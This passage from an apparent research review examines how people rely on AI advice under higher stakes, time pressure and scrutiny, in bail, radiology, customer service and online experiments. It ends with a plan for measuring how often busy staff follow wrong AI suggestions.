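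Haduong and Smith (2024), whose paper is also called *Raising the Stakes*, had online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of them. In the first experiment, some of the 85 workers expected fixed pay, and the others expected to lose part of a bonus for each wrong answer. A mistake cost 80 cents out of $2 on some reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on others.

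Workers facing the larger penalty switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one more often than workers on fixed pay did, and resisted wrong advice about as well. Those facing the smaller penalty resisted wrong advice less well. Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately.

This is weak evidence of better judgement, because accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, and guessing would give 50%. The reported effects are also close to zero. Workers with penalties changed their answers in 16.3% of cases, and workers on fixed pay in 11.6%. People who change their answers more often will make more good switches even if they can't tell good advice from bad. In a second experiment, the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction, and the benefit of the larger penalty was no longer significant.

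The order of the answers may explain part of the disagreement. Haduong and Smith's workers gave their own answer just before they saw the AI's, so higher stakes may have prompted them to reconsider their own. Johnson's participants had given theirs in an earlier round and didn't realise the same images had come back, so the AI's answer was probably the first they considered. If so, more thought should have made them more independent, but they deferred more. Johnson suggests they were too unsure of their own judgement to challenge the AI, and may have wanted to share the responsibility.

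In both experiments, people had little to check the AI against. In the cost model, a higher penalty for errors makes checking more worthwhile, but only if checking catches errors. Higher stakes may well improve a worker's decisions when she can open the order and see whether a parcel has arrived, but they may only make her more anxious if all she can do is spend longer on the same picture or review.

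Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied US judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail until trial. Just before a competitive election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often brought little measurable benefit. The change may also have had little to do with the algorithm, since judges facing voters have their own reasons to avoid releasing someone who might commit a crime.

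### Professionals who override good advice

In several professions, rejecting good advice seems to cause larger losses than accepting too much advice, though much of the worry about AI assistants is about the latter. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites studies of hiring (Hoffman et al., 2018), radiology and bail as evidence that professionals under-use algorithmic recommendations.

The latest version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

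Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight when combining them with their own, and they treated the two opinions as independent when they weren't. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each start from even odds and, after reading the same X-ray, put the chance of pneumonia at 80%. If their evidence were independent, combining it would give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both are relying on the same shadow, the second opinion adds almost no information, and the combined estimate should stay near 80%. A radiologist who still treats the opinions as independent will be too confident when the AI agrees with her.

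Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This is a strong conclusion from a setting where the radiologists had useful knowledge of their own. It applies less clearly to customer chats, where a worker has to talk to the customer anyway.

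Seeing an AI's prediction may also make people worse at using other information they have. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and patients' clinical histories. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When radiologists saw the AI's prediction alongside the history, this pattern reversed.

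That is troubling because a worker's extra knowledge often allows her to catch the AI's mistakes. A customer-service agent may have read that a customer already sent photographs and still follow a suggestion to ask for them, if the suggestion leads her to give less weight to what she read. In the error formula, this would raise her follow-when-wrong rate on the cases where she could have done better than the AI.

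People also reject good advice because of how taking it would look to others. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with an AI's recommendations. An evaluator would review their work, and the best workers could earn a better-paid second job. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

When the evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, workers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They became no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same kind of help.

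The workers seem to have feared that using the AI heavily would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, these evaluators penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on the other person's accuracy.

The bail evidence shows how much overriding can vary between people in the same job. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who saw a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant. The judges made these decisions between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released,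 so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A rule against overriding would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

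The successful judges appear to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have overreacted less to very striking events. In a customer chat, an agent might override a suggestion because the customer mentions a promise that nobody recorded, or because a different customer lied about a torn coat the day before. Both overrides would be logged the same way, as rejected suggestions.

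## What can an employer change, and how can it check the result?

An employer can change when a suggestion appears, what it contains and how often workers see one. It can also make staff use the tool, let managers see who follows its suggestions, or give some cases entirely to an AI. Researchers have tested the timing and content of suggestions on people who were short of time, but they used puzzles and simulated patients rather than a real queue of cases, so an employer that makes any of these changes has to measure the results for itself.

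### Asking for the worker's answer first

A common way to stop people accepting AI suggestions too readily is to make them answer before they see the suggestion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this still works when people are in a hurry. In the main experiment, 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, one that treated fewer symptoms scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time.

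Some participants saw two timers, one for the 20-minute session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. They could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out, but the numbers turned red.

| AI's suggestion | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Share of wrong or second-best suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Shown at once | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
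| Shown after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown at once | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, showing the suggestion before or after people answered made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw it immediately followed more bad suggestions than people who had to answer first, but they were 14 seconds faster and scored about the same. They earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83 for those who answered first.

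Answering first therefore adds the most time when agents are busiest. In the cost model, a minute during a rush is worth 2 yuan, so a 14-second delay costs about 0.47 yuan. If the 0.02-point difference in scores were real, the delay would be worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 23 yuan. Answering first also suits diagnoses better than drafted replies, because an agent who has already typed her own reply can't save any typing by using the AI's draft.

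An employer could delay the AI's suggestion only for the people and cases that need it. Participants who followed many bad suggestions in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Among the half of participants who followed bad suggestions most often, answering before seeing the suggestion raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other half did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the suggestion at once. But Swaroop and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and an employer would need to know which cases are hard before anyone has worked on them.

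Another problem is that the effects of time pressure may last after it is removed. In their smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and once they had worked under pressure, they kept up much the same pace without it. When suggestions appeared immediately, they followed 56% of bad ones in timed blocks and 51% in untimed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main experiment, where each person worked under only one condition, the gap was 18 percentage points.

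Habits that agents form during busy periods may therefore persist in quiet ones. If so, comparing an agent's busy and quiet moments, as the Alibaba regression does, could miss much of the effect of pressure.

### Facts or a recommendation

An assistant can also present the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the worker. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained to treat serious injuries. In 12 simulated cases based on real injured children, each clinician decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard a spoken report for each case, lasting about a minute and a half, and had 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

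Participants had no AI in some cases. In others, an AI summarised the facts on a screen as the report went on, and in the rest, it also gave recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when clinicians saw a screen with facts and recommendations as when they had no AI. With a screen that showed only facts, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two screens could also be due to chance. Neither screen slowed the clinicians down.

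The recommendations probably did not produce the whole gain. In about a third of the decisions for which the AI had a recommendation, the clinician moved on to the next case before it appeared. When clinicians chose their final answer before the end of the report, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with facts alone, although the screens worked the same way up to that point. The 64% excludes answers that clinicians later changed, which raises it slightly, but few changed their answers.

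The clinicians who saw a recommendation rarely changed their answer because of it. When their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they switched in 15 of 66 decisions (23%). They kept a correct answer in 29 of the 31 decisions (94%) where the recommendation was wrong. They therefore had low relative AI reliance and very high relative self-reliance. Some also worried about the legal consequences of going against a recommendation that stayed on file.

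Late recommendations are hard to avoid in an emergency because the AI receives information about the patient at the same time as the doctors. A customer-service AI can read the order history before the agent opens the chat, so its first suggestion can arrive in time. Later suggestions can still come too late if the agent replies quickly.

Telling people what not to do seems to have less effect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three kinds of AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection: a recommended treatment, a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid. The list of options to avoid changed decisions little overall, but such warnings can do harm. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatment plans, the share of participants choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

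### Showing fewer suggestions

A company can hide suggestions when the AI is unsure. Suppose an assistant is right in 85% of cases, but in only half of the 20% it is least sure about. If the company hides the suggestions in that 20%, about 94% of the rest will be right. A worker too busy to check anything would then make fewer mistakes without being more careful.

But she has to answer the cases with hidden suggestions herself. Suppose the novice from the cost model, who needs two minutes to write a reply, gets 30% of these cases wrong. If she sends every suggestion she sees without checking it, hiding the doubtful ones cuts her error rate from 15% to 11% but adds an average of 23 seconds per case. At 10 yuan per error, that is worthwhile only when a minute is worth less than about 1.05 yuan, which is true in the quiet hour but not in the rush. The practised agent, who can reply in six seconds,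 loses no time.

Hiding some suggestions may also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Some got advice every time. For the others, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer.

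| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. People's reactions depended on how skilled they thought they were, while their accuracy when working alone had no detectable effect.

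Withholding some advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in it. Among those whose own answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when they kept getting advice, and rose from 61% to 67% when some was withheld. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because these people reported less effort when they got less advice. But they estimate that effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the roughly 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance.

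The comparison may also make withholding advice look better than it is. In cases where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for an equally good alternative, even when their own choice was already good. Experts may have tired of pointless corrections rather than of advice in general, although the researchers found no sign that people who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later.

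The experiment can't show whether people who get fewer suggestions follow more wrong ones, because all of the advice was sound. Nobody was under time pressure. The result is consistent with the finding that doctors accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them, but an employer should try giving fewer suggestions to experienced staff first, since novices may do worse without the help.

### Making people use it

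Workers who rarely use a tool don't find out how good it is. An employer could make them use it for a while and then let them choose. Cao, Hu and colleagues tested this in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* with 171 sales workers at an education company in China, who booked teachers for prospective students. An algorithm could choose the teacher, or the worker could pick one from a list. For about three weeks in 2019, 59 workers could book only through the algorithm, 53 could book only from the list, and 59 could do either.

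Before the experiment, workers used the algorithm for about 21% of bookings. Afterwards, when everyone could choose again, usage was 15 to 18 percentage points higher among workers who had been forced to use it than among those who had always had a choice. Individual changes varied widely, with one worker's usage rising by 85 points and another's falling by 42.

Cao and colleagues attribute part of the rise to learning. Before the experiment, workers' use of the algorithm followed their own habits and didn't depend on how well its recent bookings had sold. Workers whose sales improved more during the forced period used it more afterwards.

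Requiring people to use the algorithm didn't seem to drive them away, since 81% of the forced group and 80% of the free-choice group stayed until the end. The requirement increased use but didn't clearly increase sales. The estimated change in the share of bookings that led to a purchase was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so the company didn't learn whether people should use the algorithm.

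The workers made only six or seven bookings a day, and the algorithm's choice replaced a search through a list. Forcing chat agents to send every suggestion would be riskier, because customers would notice some of the errors. A safer version, which nobody seems to have tested, would require agents to open and read the suggestion in routine chats for a few quiet weeks, but let them change or reject it.

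### Letting managers see who follows

In Almog's experiment, freelancers followed the AI less and became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they used it. This is a reason not to rank staff by how often they follow AI suggestions, though any company that logs the suggestions can do so.

In a simple model from the same paper, accuracy suffers because workers expect a penalty for switching to the AI's answer. The AI was right 85% of the time, so a worker who disagrees with it should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own answer. If she expects a penalty equivalent to 10 percentage points of accuracy, she will switch only when she is less than 75% sure. She then keeps her own answer when she is 80% sure, even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

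A bonus for following the AI would move the cutoff the other way. She might then switch when she was 90% sure of her own answer, and again be wrong more often. In this model, rewarding or penalising usage itself always lowers accuracy, so an employer that wants accurate work should reward accuracy instead.

Almog tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the evaluator already knew they had been carefully screened and had good records. These workers cut their use of the AI just as much as those who weren't told this, and some said the praise had given them higher expectations to live up to.

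Workers' fear of looking unsure of themselves also showed when Almog let them choose a compliment for their public profile. Among workers who expected the profile to show whether they used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose one about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

In a company that treats AI use as a sign of keeping up, pressure might instead lead staff to follow suggestions they doubt. Reporting usage by team instead of by person, and keeping individual figures from whoever decides pay, should reduce both problems, though the experiment didn't test either measure.

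### Giving some cases to the AI

Taobao went further in August 2024, when it let an AI chat with customers directly while workers supervised. Wang and colleagues report a randomised experiment from August 15 to 31 with 647 workers, 302 of whom had the AI. The AI handled only standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats. Workers could take over at any time, and monitoring software passed them a chat if the AI couldn't handle the problem or the customer sounded frustrated.

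Chats got about 3% shorter overall, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. On the standard problems, though, chats got about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. On the rest, which people still handled from start to finish, chats got about 2% shorter and ratings rose by 0.09 points.

The table splits the AI's chats by how they ended and compares each kind with similar chats that people handled alone. The changes in length are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

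| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Chat length | Rating | Repeat contacts within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software passed it on: problem beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software passed it on: customer frustrated | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

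Workers had to finish almost two thirds of the chats the AI began. They handled the technical failures well, though this took extra time, but did not do well in the chats with frustrated customers. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put less effort into these chats because they know how hard it is to win such customers back. In these chats, workers sent about nine messages after taking over from the AI, compared with ten in the others.

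The comparison is unfair to those workers, though. The software selected these customers because they were already frustrated, and matching chats on things like the type of problem and the time of day can't ensure that the customers in the comparison chats were equally upset. Frustrated customers would be likely to give low ratings however well the worker did. For the same reason, the better results when workers stepped in first don't prove that stepping in earlier would have improved the other chats.

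Frustrated customers also account for only part of the fall in ratings. When each rating change is weighted by its share of chats, about two thirds of the fall comes from chats that the AI finished alone. Those customers came back no more often than usual, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as people did. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked the AI's manner.

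The improvement in the other chats is harder to explain. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds per chat elsewhere, so they may have had more attention to spare. But the AI finished only about 2% of their chats without help, which reduced their workload too little to easily explain an improvement in all the others. The rise in ratings is statistically significant, but a repeat of the experiment could well find a smaller rise.

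The pay scheme may have affected the results too. The quality bonus didn't apply to the standard problems, which gave workers a reason to put their effort into other problems. An employer could easily test extending the bonus to rescued chats.

At this scale, the AI hardly changed the mix of cases left to people. Of an agent's 60 chats a day, the AI could have tried three or four and would have finished about one. If it could try half of the 60 with the same success rate, it would finish 10 or 11 and pass back 19 or 20, including two or three with frustrated customers. The agent would have fewer chats, but about 61% of them would be non-standard, up from 50%. Current models are far more capable than the 2024 system and would probably finish more of the standard chats, leaving people with an even larger share of hard ones.

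If the company also gives its agents an assistant, the average chat length and assistant usage rate in the logs could both change when the easy cases disappear, even if agents treat each kind of case the same way as before.

An employer also has to decide who steps in when an AI chat goes wrong. A specialist team might step in sooner, but its members would deal with angry customers all day and could lose touch with ordinary work. Taobao avoids this by having workers step in while also handling their own chats. However, a worker busy with her own chats may notice trouble late, and presumably even later during busy hours. The published results don't compare busy and quiet hours.

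### A measurement plan

An employer can find out whether busy staff accept more wrong suggestions by combining its logs with a modest amount of checking.

1. Record the workload each time a suggestion appears, including the number of open chats, the length of the queue and how long the agent has worked without a break. Record the type of case and the version of the assistant too.
2. Record what the agent did with the suggestion and how much she edited it. Tell staff that nobody will use these records to judge them individually, and keep to it.
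3. Divide the cases into workload bands, such as quiet and busy, and draw a random sample from each. Have experienced staff judge whether each suggestion was right without seeing whether the agent followed it.
4. Calculate the follow-when-right and follow-when-wrong rates for each band, comparing similar types of case.
5. Hide the suggestion in a small random share of cases, and compare speed and quality with and without it in each band.

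The checking in step 3 should not rely on the agent's final choice of category, since the suggestion may have influenced it. Using a language model for the checking also requires care. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams, a panel of language models detected the effect of giving teams an AI but missed the effect of when they received it. People should check enough of the model's judgements in each band to see whether it makes the same mistakes in both.

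### How many cases to check

Only wrong suggestions count towards the follow-when-wrong rate, so an accurate AI makes it expensive to measure. To compare two bands with rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each band needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong suggestions. For a rise from 20% to 30%, that is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, finding 290 wrong suggestions takes about 2,900 checks in each band.

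| Rise to detect | Wrong suggestions per band | Checks per band if the AI errs in 10% of cases | Checks per band if it errs in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 21,800 |

At two minutes each, 5,800 checks across two bands take about 190 hours. A company can reduce that time by checking a larger share of the cases where suggestions are likely to be wrong, such as rare problems, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

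The formula treats every case as independent, but an agent who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely to accept another. If the sample contains ten wrong suggestions from each agent, and the correlation between an agent's decisions on them is 0.1, the company needs about 1.9 times as many wrong suggestions as the formula gives, or 550 per band. With two from each agent, it needs only about 320. Sampling more agents and checking fewer cases from each is therefore better. Including the same agents in both bands also helps, because differences between agents then partly cancel out.

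### Reading the two rates

A rise in the follow-when-wrong rate can mean different things, depending on how the other rate changes. The results here are invented, and "discernment" is the measure from signal detection theory used earlier.

| Period | Follow-when-right rate | Follow-when-wrong rate | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Busy hours, company A | 72% | 30% | 1.1 |
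| Busy hours, company B | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

Agents at company A have become more willing to follow the AI's suggestions, but they can still tell good suggestions from bad ones as well as before. If the AI is usually right and its errors do little harm, the company may not need to do anything. Agents at company B have become worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Hiding doubtful suggestions or reducing the number of chats each agent handles at once would be more promising there than urging agents to change how much they use the tool.

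### What hidden suggestions can reveal

The cases with hidden suggestions let the company separate the tool's effect from the effect of the rush. If the system still generates and stores those suggestions, the company can also measure how often agents get a case wrong on their own, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The error formula uses both rates, which ordinary logs don't contain.

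Most companies won't be able to detect small effects. Suppose a company with 100,000 chats a month hides 5% of suggestions. If its chat lengths vary as much as Taobao's, it could use a month of data to reliably detect a difference of about 16 seconds, but access to Alibaba's assistant saved 5.7 seconds. Even if the company hid half of the suggestions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 7 seconds. It would have a better chance of detecting an effect if it measured the step that the assistant is meant to speed up, such as identifying the problem.

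Hiding some suggestions can also change how people respond to the ones they see. In the alien experiment, participants without timers followed more bad suggestions when they got help on only some of the puzzles than when they got it on all of them. Participants under time pressure showed no such difference. A company that hid some suggestions from every agent could therefore overestimate how often agents follow wrong ones in quiet hours, and underestimate how much a rush increases that rate. It can check for this by showing every suggestion to a random group of agents and comparing how often they follow suggestions with how often the other agents do.
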